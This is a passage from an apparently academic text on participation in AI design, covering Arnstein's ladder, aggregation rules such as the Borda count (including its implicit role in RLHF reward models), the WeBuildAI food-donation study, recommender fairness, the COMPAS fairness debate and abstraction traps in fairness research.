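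Consultation, the fourth rung, sometimes worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, often when nobody else nearby would. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead, but the residents had this influence only because the planners were willing to listen.

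Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She thought real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials were a single bloc. The ladder also ranks how much control people have, but not how important the things they control are. Residents who decided alone where to put six playgrounds would be at the top, while residents who negotiated over a city's entire housing budget would be two rungs lower, even though far more was at stake.

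### Three hard cases

Machine learning complicates the idea of participation because it already depends on enormous numbers of people. ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition, contains about 14 million pictures. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked and sorted them. People also supply data without noticing, for instance when they drive with Google Maps open.

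In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. Participation as work often happens without consent, credit or pay. In participation as consultation, designers seek people's views in short projects. Participation as justice requires long partnerships built on trust and mutual benefit. Sloane and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", which means presenting token or extractive involvement as a real share in decisions. An AI company would be doing this if it advertised its data labellers as co-designers.

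These categories describe the relationship between participants and designers, while Arnstein's ladder describes who makes the decisions. A company could, for example, work with a patients' group on excellent terms for ten years and still make every decision itself.

When the hospital's supplier pays a labeller to compare pairs of summaries, her participation is work. Her choices train the model, so she may affect its behaviour more than any patient who speaks at a meeting. Yet she can't change the instructions, reject both summaries as unsafe if the form has no such option, or decide what the supplier does with her answers. Sloane and colleagues recommend consent and fair pay for people like her, which would make the job less exploitative but wouldn't give her a say in the design. If labellers negotiated the instructions with the supplier through a union, they would have a partnership, at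 least over the instructions.

A one-day focus group of patients is consultation under both schemes, but its influence depends heavily on when it is held. Before the hospital signs a contract, the patients might persuade it to buy a different product or none. A month after the launch, they will probably be able to change only minor details, such as the font. Promising to publish a reply to each recommendation would make the patients harder to ignore, but the hospital would still make the final decision.

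A community that can stop a project is high on the ladder, and has a power that the Swedish unions lacked. But a veto can't improve anything by itself. If patients block the assistant, their records don't get better, and doctors who wanted to be home by six still have to stay and type. Somebody also has to decide who holds the veto. If the hospital picks the members of the patients' council, it can pick people who are unlikely to use the veto.

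### What AI projects let people change

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers that described participatory work on AI systems. It classified each project on four dimensions, each with four degrees of involvement. People who are *consulted* express preferences, and people who are *included* discuss options that somebody else has defined. People who *collaborate* help create the options, and people who *own* a project also shape the procedure and decide the outcome.

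| Dimension | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | All 80 wanted a better user experience, and 52 wanted AI that better fitted people's preferences and values. Eight wanted people to shape the system's scope and purpose. |
| What is on the table? | All 80 let people influence the user interface. Eight let them influence the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds. None let them rule out AI. |
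| Who is involved? | Project leads chose the participants in 74. Six worked through relationships with communities, and three involved community members throughout. |
| What form does it take? | Sixty-eight collected preferences or values, through methods such as interviews and role-play. Of these, 57 did so only once. |

The review gives no single total for projects that went beyond consultation, because a project can do so on one dimension and not on another. On the two decisions that matter most, the purpose of the system and the design of the model, one project in ten went beyond consultation. None of the 80 projects involved participants early on in deciding what their own role should be.

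The reviewers found that nobody could rule out AI partly because of how they chose the papers. They looked for projects that designed an AI system, so a team that abandoned its system after talking to residents would probably not have qualified. The prayer study by Kwon and colleagues shows that participants can lead researchers to accept leaving AI out, though the systems in that study were imaginary, so the researchers had less to give up.

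Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Many had wanted to do more, but deadlines, funding, management targets and sometimes the law prevented it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the review, reports that legislation had required some public agencies to use AI risk assessment tools, so people could discuss how the agency would use the tool but not whether it should.

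Many teams used substitutes for the people affected. Teachers played children, and actors played patients in a project on a health counselling chatbot. Other teams trained a model on each participant's preferences and let it vote in that person's place. One researcher who did this found that participants' priorities changed as they answered the questions, so a model of their earlier answers could already be out of date.

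Indirect stakeholders were especially hard to involve. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. They recruited these organisers through the 2020 ICML workshop and colleagues' recommendations, so the projects were probably better than average. Even so, the organisers usually prioritised a system's intended users, such as the medical professionals who would use a diagnostic tool. One said the field was nowhere near having patients take part in developing the algorithms.

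Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, spoke to 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them, including data workers, activists and developers. They propose a shorter ladder than Arnstein's, on which people must be informed and then consent before they can gain agency, meaning the capacity to shape the outcome. A project can inform people and get their consent but still give them no influence. In some projects, researchers informed willing participants and then tried to "fix" their opinions, much as the officials on Arnstein's second rung did.

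People outside a formal process can still have power if they control something a company needs. Ajmani and colleagues cite the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data dealings with AI firms.

### Who controls the language data?

The three projects that Birhane and colleagues examined in 2022 differ mainly in what the participants controlled. In Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, speakers of African languages built machine translation for languages the field had neglected. The community had no entry requirements or fixed roles, so a member might translate sentences one month and train a model the next. Members voted on meeting agendas and could object to or veto proposals. The project produced 46 translation benchmarks and covered 39 African languages.

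Masakhane's members ran their own research, which puts them near the top of Arnstein's ladder. But they had much less control over how their work was used afterwards. Birhane and colleagues warned that companies with more data and computing power could use the community's work in commercial products, and that speakers of the languages might get little in return.

The Māori community behind the Te Hiku project in New Zealand tried to keep control of its language data. In ten days in 2018, its members recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to let companies have the recordings. They argued that sharing the data would invite people with no connection to the language to shape its future, and they drew up data sovereignty protocols under which any technology built on it must primarily benefit Māori. The refusal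 also keeps the data from outsiders who might have built something useful with it, but the community decided that control mattered more.

The third project, the Data Cards Playbook, is a set of activities and templates for documenting datasets. Participants, for example, identify the documentation's readers and evaluate drafts. This can make a dataset easier to understand and help people notice its faults. However, the organisers set the tasks and goals in advance, so participants have little or no chance to discuss what anyone should build with the data. Birhane and colleagues point out that a well-documented dataset could still be used in a computer vision system that targets refugees.

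### Knowledge and rights

There are two main arguments for participation. One is that affected people know things designers don't, as the Denver residents did. The other is that people have a right to a say in decisions about their lives, whether or not their involvement improves the result. Bjerknes and Bratteteig quote a 1977 list of reasons that contains both, along with a third that managers may find more appealing: participation gives people realistic expectations and reduces their resistance to change.

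Critics object that participants are rarely representative. This only slightly weakens the argument from knowledge, because a single nurse can point out that the summaries omit allergies. It matters more if designers want to know how common a complaint is. It seriously weakens the argument from rights, because twelve patients chosen by the hospital have no authority to agree to anything for the rest. Birhane and colleagues add that invitations tend not to reach the worst-off, including people who can't read well or have no time.

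Choosing a group that resembles the population would help, but it wouldn't make the members answerable to anyone. The Scandinavian unions had an advantage here because workers could elect their representatives. But Ehn acknowledges that unions do not always represent the workers on the shop floor, and the typists at the newspapers had reason to feel unrepresented.

Participants also get tired. The Providence residents were attending three to five meetings a week. One woman told Arnstein that nothing ever came of the surveys, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and "my washing doesn't get done that day". Exhausted people give poor information, so a designer who wants their knowledge should ask less often and show what changed as a result. People with a right to a say, though, don't have to attend every meeting themselves. They can pass the work to a representative with the time and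 training to do it, as the Norwegian unions intended with their data stewards.

The objection that participants are uninformed is partly correct. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers most often asked for playgrounds. Most didn't know what else was possible, and she suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known they could ask for free health insurance. AI makes this problem harder because few people can predict how a change to a model will affect them, especially when the model is general-purpose and there is no particular use to discuss. But people can describe their own lives without understanding a model, and ignorance is a weak reason for an organisation to exclude them if it also controls the information. For decisions that do require technical knowledge, the Norwegians wrote a textbook and made employers give attention to training.

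The objection that participation can legitimise a system nobody should build is harder to answer. Arnstein wrote that participation without power lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides. Birhane and colleagues give an older example from British colonial Africa, where administrators ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* observes that AI can harm marginalised communities even when it works as intended. In such cases, acting on the argument from knowledge can make matters worse, because the participants' advice helps the system do its harmful job better.

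Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than none. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours. Delgado and colleagues reply that token involvement can be worse than none, because it may reinforce existing inequalities or replace more meaningful involvement. This is plausible, although their review didn't measure what happened to the people affected. Two hours with patients may well improve a summary, but the harm comes when the hospital cites those hours as proof that patients accepted the assistant.

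The argument from rights is a better defence, provided the right covers whether to build the system as well as how. Even then, participants can approve something that harms people who did not take part. Birhane and colleagues therefore argue that participation organised by companies cannot replace democratic government. A patients' council might properly decide whether the hospital uses an AI assistant to write its notes. But if the police wanted to search those notes, the council's consent would not be enough, and the decision would belong to a legislature that voters can remove.

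## Combining many people's judgements into one decision

Suppose a hospital lets a panel of patients and staff decide how its AI assistant treats old psychiatric diagnoses. The members will probably disagree, but the assistant can follow only one policy. The panel needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one decision or one training signal. Majority vote is the most familiar aggregation rule, but others use averages, weighted scores or limits on objections.

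Say the panel has three clinicians and two patients. Policy A always includes the diagnoses, B includes them only with the patient's permission, and C always leaves them out. The clinicians rank A over B over C, and the patients rank B over C over A. Under the Borda rule with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

| Policy | Points from three clinicians | Points from two patients | Total |
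|---|---|---|---|
| A. Always include | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B. Ask permission | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C. Always leave out | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Borda count, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks A first. Majority rule would choose A, the clinicians' preference. The dams-and-flows technique from value sensitive design could help the patients even more than Borda does, because if both strongly dislike A, they can block it at any threshold below 40%.

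A weakness of the Borda rule is that whoever writes the ballot can change the winner by adding an option that nobody puts first. If the hospital takes C off the ballot, A beats B by 3 to 2. Voters can also change the winner by misstating their preferences. If the clinicians pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

Other rules have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Before counting votes, the panel therefore has to make a value judgement about whether it matters more to give most members their first choice or to spare the patients their last choice.

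### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a food charity build its aggregation rule. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose where each donation went, sometimes handling more than 100 a day. 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but someone had to decide how to weigh the recipients' needs against the volunteers' driving time.

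The year-long study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. They were three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. The researchers chose eight factors based on earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation.

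Each participant first looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. A model trained on the answers estimated how much weight that person gave each factor. In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. Participants then compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the handwritten one.

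On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched participants' answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten models. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of their answers, little better than chance.

For each donation, all 23 models then ranked every eligible recipient, the Borda rule converted the rankings into points and added them up, and a dispatcher saw the top twelve and made the final choice. The votes were weighted unequally, because all but one of the participants who discussed the question thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they wanted to give staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers divided each group's votes evenly among its members, so one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient's.

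The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery service and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.

To test the algorithm, the researchers ran it on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

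| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models did better on every measure, but only in a simulation that included just some of the dispatchers' practical constraints. A program that chose recipients at random did even better on equality, with a Gini index of 32. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from breaking the dispatchers' habit of choosing the same places, which almost any algorithm would do. The votes contributed more clearly by directing more food to poorer areas, which random choice did not do.

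Lee and colleagues did not compare the voting models with a formula written by experts. Alexandros Psomas, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, later helped build a system that uses such a formula to allocate rejected truckloads of food in Indiana. It compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024, *Automating Food Drop*). In simulations for Indiana, food per person became almost equal between food banks, and drivers travelled on average only 12% further than their best route. The rule works well if people agree that fairness means equal food per person, but the WeBuildAI participants in Pittsburgh also wanted to favour poorer areas.

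All the participants in Pittsburgh said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. One recipient called the Borda method "very democratic", while another accepted it because he couldn't think of an alternative. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations, and one began to doubt her assumption that volunteers mainly wanted short drives.

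One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to income, poverty and access to food, although she still trusted the algorithm. Her reaction counts in the method's favour, because it exposed a disagreement that the charity could then discuss. Nearly all the participants were glad that a human made the final choice. One employee noted that a computer would never know which recipient loves peaches and makes pies with them.

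### Voting on car crashes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) had earlier applied the same idea to a much larger electorate, 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each visitor had judged an average of about 14 dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill its passengers or people crossing the road. The researchers built a model of each visitor's preferences. Because a car in an emergency has no time to poll 1.3 million models, they averaged the models into one. The car would then choose the option with the highest score under that model.

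In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same option as an estimated Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how little the system loses by averaging the models, not how well the models represent the visitors. The researchers could test that only with artificial voters, for whom the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The real visitors had answered far fewer questions, so their individual models may be poor.

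Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once they have the summary model. The option that model ranks highest is a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

This is convenient, but the choice was already made when the judgements were averaged. The summary model describes the public as one typical voter with some random variation, so it can't represent a split like the one on the hospital panel, where the majority rule and the Borda rule give different results. Averaging can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it keeps any prejudice that most people share. The researchers' own system considered gender and profession in deciding who dies, and they themselves asked whether a car should do this.

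### Guests, hotels and the booking site

Recommender systems decide which hotels, films or jobs a person sees first. Academic researchers had mostly judged them by how well they served the user. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) distinguished three parties: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the recommended items, and the platform. Each has its own utility, a number that measures how much it gains from a recommendation.

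*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a multistakeholder recommender as one whose ranking represents several parties' interests and so can't be read as a prediction of what the user will like. For example, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a booking site may recommend slightly more expensive hotels to earn more commission.

The simplest way to combine the three utilities is a weighted sum:

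score(u, i) = w_C × U_C(u, i) + w_P × U_P(u, i) + w_S × U_S(u, i).

Here u is the user, i is the item, and C, P and S stand for consumer, provider and system (the platform). The three weights add up to 1. Suppose a booking site is choosing between two hotels:

| | Guest's utility | Hotel's utility | Site's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small inn | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Large hotel | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

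With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the inn wins by 0.79 to 0.70. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the large hotel wins by 0.71 to 0.62, although the guest's tastes haven't changed. The formula also requires a common scale, but nobody knows how much commission would offset a slightly worse holiday.

Other rules combine the same numbers differently. Maxmin fairness, one of those discussed in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023), makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Here it would select the large hotel, because the lowest utility any of the three parties gets is 0.6 with the hotel and 0.3 with the inn.

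Burke says explicitly that the owner chooses and that the system should ultimately maximise the owner's utility. The owner has to care about the other parties because they can leave. This gives more protection to a guest who can easily book elsewhere than to a small inn that depends on the booking site for most of its customers.

Burke also suggested giving providers an artificial currency to bid for recommendations. Half of the currency would go to a protected group, such as minority-owned businesses, however few they were. If a platform had 1,000 credits, 10 minority-owned employers and 90 others, each minority-owned employer would get 50 credits and each of the others fewer than 6. The minority-owned employers could then buy exposure even if users rarely clicked on their jobs, though the platform would still decide which groups to protect.

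Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, including Burke, go further in *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), objecting that designers still define the goals, even for systems meant to do social good, and that users mostly react to what designers build. They want users, creators and others to help set the goals and decide how to measure success. In the booking example, guests and hotels would have a say in the weights.

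### The voting rule inside RLHF

RLHF has no ballot, but it also combines the judgements of people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard way of training a reward model, with one set of scores for all raters, implicitly follows the Borda rule. An answer's Borda count is

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ_b p(a, b),

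where n is the number of possible answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b. An answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The theorem states that the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

If the hospital panel compared the three policies in pairs, A would win 60% of its comparisons with the other two, B 70% and C 20%, in proportion to their 6, 7 and 2 points. The reward model would therefore give B the highest score, although most of the panel prefers A to B. If the developer asked only about A and B, A would score higher.

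The proof depends on how training sets the scores. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often than the scores predict, lowers it if it wins less often, and stops when the predicted and actual wins match, apart from a small correction. An answer that wins more often across all its comparisons therefore ends up with a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of answers, and pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random. The reward model must be able to give any answer any score, and training must include a small penalty on large scores. This penalty causes the correction. Real developers have limited data and don't choose pairs this evenly, so the theorem describes a tendency of the method and may not hold exactly for a particular chatbot. In a small experiment with artificial data, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

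The Borda rule ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 users each lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 users each gain 50. Mentioning the grants produces a net gain of 920 points but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

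Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method, however much data it has, can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, because raters report which answer they prefer but not by how much. The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when disagreement between raters looks like the same random noise for every answer. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

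Their own method makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version of the new model that used the bottom of each answer's predicted range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

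With this method, an answer can lose if some raters would score it very badly. However, the disagreement in the experiment was between two sets of instructions, so it is not yet clear whether the method would help a minority of people.

### When people reject every option

An aggregation rule can only choose from the options it is given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines school assignment in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank any of the city's 72 public elementary schools, and an algorithm matched them to their preferred schools where possible. By 2018, the system had made segregation worse, and the school board voted to redesign it.

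Some families were offered a choice of schools but couldn't use it, because they had no car and there was no school bus. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to find a good school. Families couldn't express that demand by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi add that even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

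They still think collecting preferences can be useful, especially when the people involved have fairly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI in support. They suggest letting families say which features of a school matter to them, help set the system's priorities, and discuss both with each other. WeBuildAI did some of this by taking the factors in its models from interviews, but the models could only decide who got each donation, so a food pantry that needed a refrigerator couldn't vote for one. Adding "none of these" to a ballot would record that people reject the options, but it would help only if someone then had to produce better ones.

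### Models do not deliberate

When a model votes for a patient, its vote can't change in response to what a nurse says. The person a model represents may not have a settled view either. One employee in Pittsburgh prioritized travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but poverty and income when she wrote her own rules. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it seemed more realistic, although the one based on her rules appealed to her as an ideal. A different procedure might have used the other model to cast her vote.

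Lee and colleagues can reply that building the models made people think. Some participants noticed and corrected inconsistencies in how they applied their principles, and they could retrain their models afterwards. Lee and colleagues also argue that modelled voters have little opportunity to cheat, since the same model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. This is plausible for food donations, although they hadn't tested it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate a chatbot's answers do have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

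Researchers still propose letting models vote. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that models contributed by different people could govern a shared AI system by Borda vote, but its researchers ran their own system centrally.

Discussion requires people to answer one another's arguments, unlike thinking alone, and the Swiss city of Winterthur has combined it with an algorithm. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents, from a committee chosen by lot, distributed about 379,000 Swiss francs among cultural projects. The residents agreed on eight aims for the money and discussed the 121 proposals in groups before voting individually. The algorithm counted both the groups' assessments and the individual votes, and funded 43 projects. Each came with a "voting receipt" showing how much of its support came from individuals and how much from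 the groups. This process takes far more of people's time than using a model, so it suits an annual budget better than decisions about 100 food donations a day.

### When the minority always loses

A minority can lose every vote under majority rule, and the Borda rule doesn't reliably prevent this. The Winterthur algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which does more for minorities. It divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose ten residents have 100,000 francs to spend, and six want theatre while four want a skate park. If they fund the most popular projects first, theatre could take all the money. Under equal shares, each resident controls 10,000 francs, so the four can fund a skate park that costs up to 40,000.

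The same principle can apply to a series of decisions, where a group that keeps losing gains more influence over later ones. Researchers are still working on such rules, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes one for making proportional decisions over time. In Pittsburgh, a rule like this could let the recipients' models determine some of the donations outright, so that the staff's models don't always outweigh them.

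It wouldn't help the two patients on the hospital panel, because the hospital is setting one policy on psychiatric diagnoses. A patient whose psychiatric history reaches the eye clinic gains little from winning a later vote on the font. If the panel chooses A, she needs some way to challenge what the assistant does with her record.

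## Fairness and accountability to affected people

A patient whose psychiatric history reaches the eye clinic might complain that the hospital's AI assistant mishandled her record, and might also suspect that it treats psychiatric patients worse than others. To check that suspicion, she would need figures for other patients and a definition of unfair treatment. For either complaint, someone must be obliged to answer her. Researchers on fairness and accountability have offered many definitions of unfair treatment, but much less help with getting an answer.

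### Three sources of bias

In their 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies people something good, or gives them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They sorted bias by its origin, as Simon, Wong and Rieder recount in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020).

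Preexisting bias comes from the attitudes of designers or of society, and usually enters a system unintentionally. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, from algorithms built for another context, and from attempts to turn human judgements into numbers. Emergent bias appears once people are using the system, because social values have changed or the users differ from those the designers expected.

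The hospital's assistant could have all three kinds of bias. If it learned from old notes in which doctors doubted women's reports of pain, its summaries might cast doubt on them too. If it could process only the latest 50 pages of a record, it would miss more about people with long illnesses. And if its designers intended the summaries for doctors, opening them to patients would put those who don't know the medical terms at a disadvantage. Correcting the old notes would address only the first of these problems.

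Machine learning researchers have mostly tried to correct bias by changing the data before training, the algorithm during training or the outputs afterwards, so that the results satisfy a chosen measure of fairness. Simon and colleagues report the criticism that this research concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias.

### From employment tests to risk scores

Attempts to measure fairness are older than machine learning. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) traces them to American disputes in the 1960s and 1970s over educational and employment tests. Researchers at the time proposed mathematical definitions of a fair test and found that some were incompatible.

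When civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers' use of risk classes to set prices, the industry answered that fairness was a complex technical matter. The debate moved from whether insurers should sort people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

Workshops on fairness in machine learning began in 2014, and the field got its standard example in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined a risk score called COMPAS. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable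 for both groups. By late 2020, more than 1,000 academic papers had cited ProPublica's article.

### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were true and that the disagreement was unavoidable. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that labels people high or low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

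The base rate (p) is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk, so 1 − FNR is the share it labels high risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk.

The identity follows from counting people. The tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong label for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

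Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

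The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will never reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to the group with the higher rate of reoffending.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. So no tool could have had the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups, unless it never wrongly labelled anyone high risk. At the cut-off ProPublica used, Chouldechova's figures imply false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A large part of this gap remained after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

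### Whose errors count

Each quantity in the identity matters most to a different set of people. A judge who reads the scores wants equal PPVs, so that "high risk" means the same thing whoever the defendant is. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate, because a false positive could put him in jail. Potential victims have most reason to care about the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the tool misses.

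These positions depend on how the tool is used. If a hospital gives extra care to patients labeled high-risk, a false positive costs it some money, while a false negative leaves a sick person without help. Patients would then want low false negative rates, and the hospital's accountants would care more about PPV.

Equalising one measure across groups can harm people who depend on another. In the example above, the tool could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 0.05 and keep its PPV at 0.8, but only by missing 80% of that group's reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimated that the same approach would miss about 70% of black reoffenders.

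She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. Suppose both groups had a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, and the PPV, the share of high-risk labels that are correct, was 89% in the first group and 67% in the second. Innocent members of the first group would be better off than before. But a judge who treated all high-risk labels alike would be wrong more often about people labeled high-risk in the second group than in the first.

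The harm from a wrong label depends on the penalty attached to it. If a high-risk label means 12 months in prison and a low-risk label means none, then under the original tool, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months in the first group and 0.6 months in the second. Someone has to decide whether that difference is acceptable. Choosing a fairness measure is one way to decide, and it is often done without asking either group.

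Defendants could also dispute the base rates. The data include only reoffenders whom the authorities identified, and Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, police records are a poor proxy for crime, and error rates calculated from those records may be misleading to compare.

### Five abstraction traps

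Computer scientists often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a practice they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this practice defeats fairness research, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the software inside them. The paper describes five traps that fairness research can fall into.

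The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that determines what happens to people. A company might guarantee that its risk scores keep racial disparities below some limit as long as courts follow the scores. But judges follow some recommendations and ignore others, and if a judge overrules the tool mainly to release white defendants, the guarantee no longer holds.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they assume that a tool will work the same way in a new setting. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators developed by French engineers that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity. Fairness software built for hiring can fail just as badly in court, where a false positive may take away a defendant's freedom rather than waste an employer's time on one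 interview.

The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the full meaning of fairness. Under US employment guidelines, a hiring test is suspect if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Fairness researchers have turned this threshold into a measure of bias, but a program that checks only the 80% figure cannot account for the legal arguments that follow. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused to use an equally effective and less discriminatory test.

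A new technology can also change the organisation that adopts it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians, already in a power struggle, fought over who could run the scanners and who could interpret the results.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology. American courts use risk scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and Selbst and colleagues suggest finding out whether missing a hearing is a sign of poverty. If defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the journey, a court might do better to pay their bus fare than to improve the score.

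Measurement is still useful. ProPublica's comparison fell into the framing trap because it covered the scores but not the judges' decisions, yet it gave black defendants better evidence of unequal treatment than they'd had before. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole society, but they ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the institution that will use the tool. They warn that researchers can end up favouring the groups they already know, while the people subject to a technology usually have little voice.

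### Who has to answer, and to whom

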